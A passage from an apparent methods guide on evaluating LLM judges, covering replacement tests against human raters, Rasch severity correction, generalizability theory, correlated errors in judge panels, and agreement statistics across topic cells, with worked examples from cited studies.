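| 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 0.04 | 0.096 | −0.056 | −0.104 |

So a margin of "10% more disagreement" in the panel allows the judge to disagree with people 15% more than they disagree with one another (0.46 instead of 0.40 in the second row). By this standard, GPT-4's pairwise gap of 0.04 on the reasons given in commit messages, where human alpha was 0.69, is just within the permitted 0.05, though sampling error could still make it fail. Its gap of 0.17 on what the commits changed is far outside the permitted 0.06.

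### Evidence that the test works

Omar and colleagues chose *c* by simulation. They assigned each item one of four labels as correct, then simulated people and judges with set error rates. With 200 items and *c* at 0.1, judges that were more accurate than the people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed about 1% of the time. At the same rate of wrong passes, AltRA-Test accepted more of the good judges than the Alternative Annotator Test did, especially when there were few items. AltRA-Test worked just as well when each simulated person labeled only one item.

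Real datasets rarely come with correct labels, but one collection of small photographs does. People labeled the photographs with an average accuracy of 94%. Eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but naming the object in a photograph is a much clearer task than applying most chatbot rubrics.

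The main experiment covered 18 judges and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with 300 items from each dataset. Not every judge can process every medium, so there were 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Of these, 71 (35%) passed with a standard prompt that had the judge reason first, and 95 (47%) passed with each judge's best prompt.

Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the task than on the judge. Every judge, including small open models, passed for star ratings of restaurant reviews. With the standard prompt, none passed for hate speech, persuasiveness or the intensity of loneliness. For loneliness, human alpha was 0.90, and no judge's mixed panel got above 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most successful judge and passed for 16 datasets with at least one prompt.

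The count of 95 combinations is probably somewhat too high, because trying several prompts gives an unsuitable judge more chances to pass by luck. If such a judge has a 5% chance of passing with any one prompt, and a developer tries five, it has about a 23% chance of passing at least once if the results are independent. Results for similar prompts won't be independent, so the true figure is lower. It would still be safer to choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

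Whether a judge passes also depends on the test. On the nine datasets where both could run, AltRA-Test and the older Alternative Annotator Test gave the same result for 68 of 94 combinations, a Cohen's kappa of only 0.44. Nine judges passed AltRA-Test on a dataset about irony, where none passed the older test, but on a dataset about chatbot safety, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Without correct labels, there is no way to tell which test was right.

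### How many items to collect

About 100 items are often enough to test a judge. In the simulations, AltRA-Test accepted 88% of the better judges with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. In the real data, judges that passed with 300 items typically first passed with about 110. That figure leaves out every judge that failed with 300 items, and a judge that first passes with 110 may have passed by luck, so it is better to treat 100 as a minimum than as a target.

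Pass-or-fail scores need more items. With two labels instead of four, AltRA-Test accepted only 82% of the better judges even with 200 items, because people and judges agree more often by chance, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Many chatbot rubrics consist entirely of pass-or-fail criteria, so this problem will be common.

Omar and colleagues also built an equivalence version of their test, which is much harder to pass. With *c* at 0.125, a simulated judge exactly as accurate as the human raters passed 7% of the time with 100 items and only 52% with 300.

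### Shared errors and minority views

Both the Alternative Annotator Test and AltRA-Test use agreement with human raters as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the judge shares with those raters. A judge also loses credit when it is right and the human raters are wrong. Omar and colleagues simulated human raters who tended to choose one particular wrong label. Better judges passed every time if they had the same tendency, but only 91% of the time if they didn't.

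A judge can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters. The chatbot safety dataset has labels from 123 people, whom Omar and colleagues divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters. When they ran the test separately within each group, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna all failed among the Latinx raters, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

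These failures were all narrow, and a judge tested 13 times is likely to fail at least once, so they are weak evidence that the models misjudge what Latinx users consider unsafe. They are still a good reason to collect more labels from that group before replacing any human raters.

### When people barely agree

In the last row of the margin table, human alpha is 0.04 and the mixed panel's alpha is allowed to fall below zero, so a judge that labels at random could pass. In the simulations, random judges never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but they passed in 6% to 12% of runs when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05.

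Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below this threshold. All seven audio judges, using their best prompts, passed on one of these five, a set of synthetic speech ratings with a human alpha of 0.05. The judges may be no worse than the human raters there, but matching raters who agree so little has little value. When human agreement is this low, improving the rubric will help more than running a replacement test.

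A developer who wants a judge to pass could also abuse the test by comparing the judge with careless raters, whose agreement is low. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human agreement alongside the test's result and to describe who the raters were.

### Choosing the margin

The two non-inferiority tests set their margins in nearly opposite ways. Calderon and colleagues give the judge a larger margin when comparing it with experts, who are expensive and usually reliable, and a smaller one when human agreement is low. AltRA-Test widens the margin as human agreement falls, because some disagreement is normal in subjective tasks. Each rule has a rationale, but the difference between them shows that statistics alone do not determine the margin.

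The harm from a wrong score seems a better guide to choosing the margin, *c*, than the cost of raters or their disagreement. Experts on drug interactions are expensive, but that is a poor reason to accept more mistakes about drug interactions. A developer who is only comparing drafts of a prompt could reasonably accept a *c* of 0.1, while one certifying medical advice should choose a much smaller margin and collect more items. Both should fix the margin before seeing the judge's scores, because in the earlier example with Ana, raising it from 10 to 20 points was enough to turn a loss into a win.

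Both tests also compare the judge with one typical person, so a pass supports giving the judge one place on a panel of three, but not replacing the whole panel. A project that switches from the majority vote of three people to the judge alone loses the accuracy that pooling their ratings adds.

### An application to student essays

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) examined whether LLMs could serve as one of the graders of German students' written responses. The students had researched questions in economics and medicine online. Two to five people had graded the 631 responses on a total of 103 criteria. The researchers used open-weight models because data protection ruled out sending students' work to a commercial provider, and they tried 15 of them with 523 prompt configurations.

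With the best combination of model and prompt, replacing one human rater with an LLM maintained or raised alpha on 91 of the 103 criteria, and LLMs passed the Alternative Annotator Test on 90.

The best of so many configurations will usually do better in the test than it would on new responses, unless the researchers choose it using one set of responses and test it on another. Some criteria also had only two graders, fewer than the three that Calderon and colleagues recommend. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that LLMs can support grading but must still be checked against human grades. A university that followed their results would still need people to grade the other 13 criteria.

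## Severity, repeated scoring and panels of judges

A judge may fail a replacement test because it is a point too strict, which a developer can correct by adding a point to its scores. But it may also fail because it scores the same answer differently on different runs, or because it ranks answers differently than people do, and adding a point would fix neither problem. A single alpha doesn't distinguish these cases because it combines the effects of item quality, rater severity, criterion difficulty and random noise.

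*Severity* is a rater's consistent tendency to score lower than others on the same items. Many-facet Rasch models estimate severity and correct scores for it. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from severity and how much from other sources, and predicts how much extra raters or runs would improve reliability.

### The many-facet Rasch model

In the original Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, introduces extensions that add further variables, or "facets", such as raters and scoring criteria. A common version for ordered scores is:

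log(chance of the next higher score / chance of the current score) = item quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold

The left side is the log odds that a rater gives, say, a 4 rather than a 3. Criterion difficulty is high if even good answers seldom score well on that criterion. Each step of the scale has its own threshold, so the step from 4 to 5 can be harder than the step from 3 to 4.

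Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.5, the rater a severity of 0.5, the criterion a difficulty of 0.2 and the step a threshold of 0.3. The log odds are 0.5, so the rater chooses the higher of the two scores 62% of the time. For a rater whose severity is 1.5, the log odds are −0.5, so that rater chooses the higher score 38% of the time.

With pass-or-fail scores, the model can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the answers. Suppose Ana and Ben score the same 200 answers and agree on 160. Ana alone passes 30 of the other 40, and Ben alone passes 10. When only one of them passes an answer, the odds that it was Ana depend only on the difference between their severities, because the answer's quality cancels out. Ben is therefore more severe by log(30/10), or about 1.1. Ana would pass an answer 75% of the time if Ben would pass it half the time.

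Suppose only Ana scores chatbot X and passes 65% of its answers, while only Ben scores chatbot Y and passes 60%. On the answers they both scored, Ana's pass rate was 10 percentage points higher than Ben's. If Y's answers resemble those shared answers, Ana would have passed about 70% of Y's answers, so Y is probably the better chatbot.

Without the 200 shared answers, nobody could tell whether the gap between 65% and 60% came from the chatbots or the raters. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for a widely used Rasch program, warns that results are ambiguous when raters fall into groups with no link between them. The link can be indirect. If Ana shares items with Ben, and Ben shares items with Chloe, the model can compare Ana with Chloe. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* scored every response, so it could have linked the three pairs of people if it was equally strict with each batch.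 *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having all raters score one common set of linking items if most items will get only one score.

Human scores may need this correction as much as a judge's. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzed the scores that 15 trained people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. By raw averages, T5 scored highest among the models. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. The raters for one of these two models included an unusually strict person who also avoided the ends of the scale.

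The new ranking is less reliable than it looks. The researchers could not estimate one model for all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate model to each, and separate models do not automatically share a zero point. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

The thresholds can also reveal a fault in the scale itself. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine LLMs rated social media comments on a hate speech questionnaire. On the item about violence, alpha among the models was 0.76, but the thresholds were out of order, so at least one of the five answer options was not the most likely choice for any comment. The usual fix is to merge options.

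### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the severity of 12 LLM judges from four providers on 1,400 English essays and 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam scored from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. Each judge scored each Portuguese essay at least three times. This would be impractical for a human panel, but all the model calls in the study cost about $460.

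On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored on average 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlations would think the judges nearly interchangeable.

On the English essays, the average scores of the eleven LLM judges spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while those of two trained people differed by about 1%. A wider range is expected with more raters, but the standard deviation of severity, which depends less on the number of raters, was also 8 to 15 times larger among the judges.

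It is more certain that the judges differ in severity than that most of them are too strict. The Portuguese human scores come from websites that correct practice essays, and the data don't identify who gave them. A 2026 conference abstract, *Judging the Judges*, also reports an LLM that was about as severe as a human expert. Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the judges stayed in much the same order of severity in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but not in English (0.56).

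The simplest correction is to have people score some essays, calculate the judge's average difference from them, and subtract it from all the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tested this and two more elaborate methods on essays that played no part in the correction:

| Correction | Essays with human scores | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
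| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays are enough to get most of the benefit of the simple correction. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, including mistakes in the human scores. At a pass mark of 600, one strict judge, Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction and 10% after. But wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

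A single correction also assumes that a judge is equally strict with good and bad essays. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below them for the strongest. Part of this pattern is misleading, because the essays with very low human scores include some that people scored too harshly. The English essays allow a fairer check, which sorts them by one person's scores and compares the judges with another's. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in one.

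Severity changed with every model update that Sunkavalli examined:

| Older and newer model | Change in average score (points) | Change in quadratic weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
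| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 for scoring essays, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. Correcting each version separately with 100 human-scored essays removes the false decline on average, although any one correction may be off by about 13 points.

Sunkavalli predicted that updates would shift severity but leave agreement with people unchanged, but kappa clearly moved in four of the five comparisons. Monitoring severity directly is still more efficient than monitoring kappa. If both versions score the same 20 essays, a paired t-test would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needs about 100 essays. The test requires no human scores and gives the size and direction of the shift, which a change in kappa does not.

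Several other predictions failed. Correcting for severity did not convincingly change which judges ranked highest by kappa, though the test could have missed small changes. Averaging three runs did not make the judges as accurate as a second trained person, except on one of the four English sets.

The study also looked for *halo*, where a rater's overall impression affects the scores for separate criteria. The planned comparison suggested that judges might show more halo than trained people, but a later check on the same essays and criteria found no sign of this, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo in six cheaper judges.

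### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, starts from a study in which several raters score the same items, preferably more than once. The scores then yield a variance for each source. These are Sunkavalli's figures for the Portuguese essays:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 14,552 | 60% |
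| Judges' severity | 4,048 | 17% |
| Judges favouring different essays or essay topics | 3,716 | 15% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 1,877 | 8% |

The second step predicts the reliability of other designs. With *J* judges and *R* runs of each:

reliability = essays / (essays + (severity + favouring) / *J* + runs / (*J* × *R*))

If only the ranking of the essays matters and the same judges score all of them, severity drops out of the formula.

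| Judges | Runs of each | Reliability of the scores | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Running one judge three times raises the reliability of the scores from 0.60 to just 0.63, because more runs reduce only the smallest of the four variances. Running three similarly priced judges once each costs about the same and raises reliability to 0.82.

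A single judge can look much better if a paper measures only whether the judge would repeat its own scores. The formula for this leaves out severity and favouring, and gives 0.89 for one run on the same data. By this measure, nine of Sunkavalli's judges reached 0.80 with one run and the other three with two. Both figures are correct, but 0.89 does not measure whether another judge would give the same scores.

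Like an ICC, reliability also depends on how much the items differ. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. In addition, no formula can estimate the variance between judges from a study of one judge with one prompt.

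### Repeating one judge

Sunkavalli's judges were fairly stable from run to run, but others are not. On MT-Bench, the most consistent of Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61% of cases. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the three judges decide whether summaries were consistent with their source articles:

| Judge | Alpha across three runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, randomness off |
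|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote over three runs raises accuracy, measured as the average of the rates for consistent and inconsistent summaries, by one to three points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off randomness makes judges worse, but each drop is no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. In Sunkavalli's study, turning it off removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs and moved no judge's average by more than nine points, so it seems an easy way to make scores more stable.

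Noise between runs matters less when a developer needs only an average over many items. *MÖVE* had GPT-4o Mini score 200 outputs per task ten times, and the 95% intervals around the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

Some errors recur on every run. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed models that answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts at a question gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller version of the model was less consistent but about equally accurate. GPT-4.1 is an old model and was answering questions, not judging, but repeated judging has the same limit because more runs can only bring a judge closer to its usual verdict.

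### How many votes a panel is worth

Different judges can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this with the average correlation *r* between the errors of *k* judges:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. On the 1,000 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. Having the judges reason step by step raised the correlation.

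All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

"Wrong" here means different from the majority of the 100 people, and many of the pairs deeply divided them. If people split 55 to 45 and every judge gives the less popular answer, the formula counts nine matching errors where some readers would see none. But this can't fully explain the result, because the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

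*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of benchmark results and 42% on another, at least about twice the chance rate. More accurate models shared more errors, so shared errors may persist as judges improve.

A common remedy is to choose judges from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If two judges wrongly accept a share *p* and a share *q* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both accept is:

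*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two average correlations for pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, among 15 open-weight models. They used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairs from the same family shared errors on 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. An accurate second judge from the same developer may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another developer.

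### When a panel helps

The nine-judge panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of the four tasks:

| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

But a developer needs a set of correct labels to identify the best judge. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* says that a well-known 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured panels, compared them with the average judge. This helps to reconcile that study with the table.

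A panel can also beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but their combined verdict was still better than any single judge's. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a family helped more than adding a prompt.

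Effective votes alone therefore don't predict whether a panel is worthwhile. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the accuracy of a panel's vote also depends on how often the votes split evenly and whether they lean towards the right answer. If the judges are about equally good, even two effective votes are better than one, but if one judge is far better than the others, they will outvote it when it is right.

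The case for panels is stronger for scores than for votes, because averaging also evens out differences in severity between judges. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the MT-Bench questions and scored one another's answers. With one judge and one answer per question, the judge's severity accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's average score. Adding questions doesn't reduce this variance, because the judge is equally strict on the new ones.

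These judges were not equally strict with every model, so the choice of judge also affected the ranking. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place when it judged itself, and came last in the panel's ranking. The researchers drew repeated samples with five judge calls per question and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

| Use of the five calls | Different top model |
|---|---|
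| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score the same answer | 27% |
| Each judge scores one of five answers, in rotation | 20% |

Rotation costs no more than using one judge if all the judges charge the same. It works by cancelling each judge's average difference from the panel, so it can't remove a bias the whole panel shares.

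Judges can have such a bias and still be highly reliable. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted Rasch models to the scores that 17 small judges and eight people gave 1,600 news summaries. The quality estimates had a reliability of 0.95 for the judges and 0.86 for the people, but the two sets correlated at only 0.37. The low correlation is partly due to the crowdworkers among the eight people. In Narayanan's study, too, the crowdworkers' ratings of these summaries had little in common with the experts'. With only the three experts and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation was 0.69.

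Projects that use a panel often send people only the items on which the judges disagree. This helps resolve doubtful cases but misses errors the judges share, so people should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. Gorbett and colleagues find some shared errors without human labels by giving both judges a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both judges accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The check misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

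## Agreement by topic area and task

Raters may score a chatbot's answers, document summaries and draft letters on several criteria, across topics from cookery to medicines. A *cell* is one combination of task, topic area and criterion, such as the accuracy of answers about medicines. Three tasks, five topics and four criteria make 60 cells. If two people score the same 600 outputs on all four criteria, and the outputs are spread evenly across tasks and topics, each cell has only 40 outputs.

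Agreement can vary a great deal between cells, and a single overall figure can hide this. When Omar and colleagues tested whether judges could replace human raters, the result depended more on the dataset than on the judge. A compromise is to merge similar cells, as Burkert and colleagues do by grouping M-GATE's 30 languages into three tiers. It is safest to choose the groups before seeing any agreement figures, because otherwise a cell with low agreement can be put in a group whose high overall agreement hides it.

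### Agreeing about the topic but not the answers

Suppose a chatbot has a reputation for being bad at law and good at cookery. Two raters know this and don't bother to read its answers. Each fails a random 90% of the legal answers and a random 10% of the cookery answers. With 100 answers per topic, the typical result is:

| | Law | Cookery | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters fail the answer | 81 | 1 | 82 |
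| Only one rater fails it | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Both pass it | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Within each topic, the raters agree on 82% of answers, exactly as often as chance predicts, so kappa is 0. Across both topics combined, each rater fails half of the answers, so the agreement expected by chance drops to 50%. The same 82% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.64, which many papers would call "substantial".

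The arithmetic is correct, and the raters do agree on which topic has more failures. But their scores don't help a developer find the bad legal answers.

This happens whenever failure rates differ between topics. For coefficients based on pooled label shares, such as Scott's pi, the expected disagreement over all topics is:

overall = average within topics + 2 × variance of the topics' failure rates

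In the example, expected disagreement after pooling is 0.18 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.50. The variance between topics, here 0.16, can't be negative, so pooling never lowers the coefficient below its value within topics, and usually raises it. The same inflation occurs if a test set mixes outputs from a very good chatbot and a very bad one. To avoid it, a researcher can calculate expected agreement separately for each topic and average the results before applying the formula, which gives a kappa of 0 in the example.

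### Equally careful raters, different kappas

Comparing kappas between topics can also mislead when the raters do read the answers. Suppose two raters each misjudge 10% of outputs, independently, whatever the topic. They then agree on 82% of outputs in every topic. In a topic where half the outputs truly fail, their kappa is 0.64.

If only 5% of the outputs should fail, each rater fails 14% of the outputs, 4.5% correctly and 9.5% by mistake. Expected agreement is then 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76, and kappa is 0.25. A developer who ranked topics by kappa might rewrite the rubric for the second topic, even though the raters were just as careful there.

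The low kappa is still a useful warning against acting on a single "fail" in the second topic, where only 32% of the outputs that one rater fails are real failures. When both raters fail an output, it is a real failure 81% of the time.

Observed agreement is 82% in both topics only because these raters are equally likely to misjudge good and bad outputs, so it is not necessarily the better figure to compare. The table also includes a more lenient pair, who each miss 30% of real failures but wrongly fail only 2% of good outputs.

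| | Wrong on 10% of all outputs: half truly fail | Wrong on 10% of all outputs: 5% truly fail | Lenient: half truly fail | Lenient: 5% truly fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 82% | 82% | 77% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

For the lenient pair, observed agreement changes a lot but kappa changes only a little. So we can't safely compare either figure between topics with different failure rates unless we know what kind of mistakes the raters make.

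Adding likely failures to the topic where failures are rarer would bring the two topics' failure rates closer together. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, suggests keeping this enriched test set separate from one with the natural mix of outputs.

### What to show for each cell

In the invented results below, raw agreement is 90% in all three topics, and almost everything else differs.

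| | Medicines | Exercise | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared items | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Raters per item | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both fail / only one fails / both pass | 30 / 10 / 60 | 1 / 5 / 44 | 8 / 2 / 10 |
| Raw agreement (95% interval) | 90% (83% to 94%) | 90% (79% to 96%) | 90% (70% to 97%) |
| Agreement on fails | 86% | 29% | 89% |
| Agreement on passes | 92% | 95% | 91% |
| Prevalence of "fail" | 35% | 7% | 45% |
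| Cohen's kappa (approximate 95% interval) | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.91) | 0.23 (−0.22 to 0.69) | 0.80 (0.53 to 1) |

For exercise, when one rater failed an output, the other also failed it only 29% of the time. This figure comes from just six outputs, so it may be due to chance. The kappa interval is also too wide to rule that out, running from below zero to fairly good agreement. Diet has the highest kappa, but its 20 shared items are too few to conclude that its raters agree more than those for medicines.

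Menzner and Leidner recommend looking at prevalence and at agreement on positives and negatives for each label, alongside any overall coefficient. This works equally well for each cell in a table of topic areas and tasks. If there is an LLM judge, the table also needs figures for agreement between the judge and each person on the same items.

### Small cells and false alarms

Agreement of 90% on 50 items is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 96%. By Arize's rule of thumb, a percentage based on 100 independent items has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way in the worst case, and one based on 400 has a margin of 5 points. With three tasks and five topics, a 5-point margin for every combination of task and topic would require two people to each score the same 6,000 outputs.

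When topics have few shared items, chance alone can also make agreement appear to differ between them. If raters truly agree 85% of the time in each of 20 topics, and each topic has 50 shared items, the lowest topic will typically come out at about 75% and the highest at about 94%. Readers will probably look for a reason the lowest topic is so difficult, even though its true agreement rate is the same as the others'.

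Significance tests alone don't prevent this. If no topic differs from the rest, testing all 20 at the usual 5% level produces one false alarm on average and has a 64% chance of producing at least one. Testing each topic at 0.25% (5% divided by 20) keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but with 50 items per topic, this stricter test would usually miss a topic where true agreement was only 70%.

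It seems better to use the usual test as a first screen, then have raters score new outputs in any topic it flags. If nothing is wrong with a flagged topic, a second test on the new outputs will flag it in the same direction only about once in 40 times. The new estimate should exclude the original outputs, because their unusual results are why the topic was flagged.

### Partial pooling

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between reporting each cell separately and reporting only the overall average. It moves each cell's figure towards the average, and moves small cells the furthest:

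estimate = *w* × cell's own figure + (1 − *w*) × average of all cells

The weight *w* is *V*/(*V* + *S*), where *V* is the variance of true agreement across cells and *S* is the sampling variance of one cell's figure. A researcher can estimate *V* by taking the variance of the observed figures and subtracting the part due to sampling.

Suppose agreement averages 85%, and true agreement varies between topics with a standard deviation of 5 points. This is what happens to a topic with an observed agreement of 70%:

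| Shared items | Weight on the topic's own figure | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 78% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 73% |
| 800 | 0.94 | 71% |

On average this makes the estimates more accurate. For topics with 50 items, the typical error falls from about 5 points to 3.6.

However, partial pooling can hide a real outlier. Suppose the raters agree on only six of ten answers about drug interactions because the rubric doesn't define which interactions count as serious. The partially pooled estimate is 81%, which looks unremarkable. The method assumes that topics vary moderately around a common average, and a topic with a flawed rubric doesn't fit that assumption.

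Printing the raw count, such as "6 of 10", beside the partially pooled estimate is an easy safeguard. If mistakes in a topic could be dangerous, collecting more scores there is better than relying on data from unrelated topics such as cookery. Partial pooling also suits raw agreement better than kappa, because kappas from topics with different failure rates have no natural common average.

### Nineteen models and 92 pairs

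*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Its results show how much a single overall score can hide. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

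The models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. The benchmark uses only pairs where that researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A limit on how often one proposal could appear reduced the set to 92 pairs. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of them, and the others scored between 41% and 59%. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would score 77%.

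If 19 models chose independently at random, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%, and the standard deviation of their scores would be 5.2 points. The actual standard deviation is 5.1. The overall scores are therefore poor evidence that any of the models can do the task, and the ranking means very little. Baig and colleagues also caution against comparing models, because the interval around each score extends about 10 points either way.

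Fable 5 was right on 51 (69%) of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. That is hard to explain as luck, even for the best of 19 models, although luck is somewhat more plausible because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Fable 5's overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing.

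People showed no such drop. Before the limit on repeated proposals was applied, other researchers agreed with the benchmark's labels on 79% of the pairs with different questions and 83% of those with the same question. Fable 5 is therefore perhaps 10 points behind people on one type of pair and 60 points on the other.

This is probably because the models disregarded the rubric's instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Their written justifications suggest that the question drove 42% of their predictions when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% otherwise. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, which fits this explanation but amounts to only about three pairs.

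The human figure of 77% is uncertain too. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who supplied the label. They excluded seven tied pairs. The figure ranged from 70% to 82% depending on how they limited repeated proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

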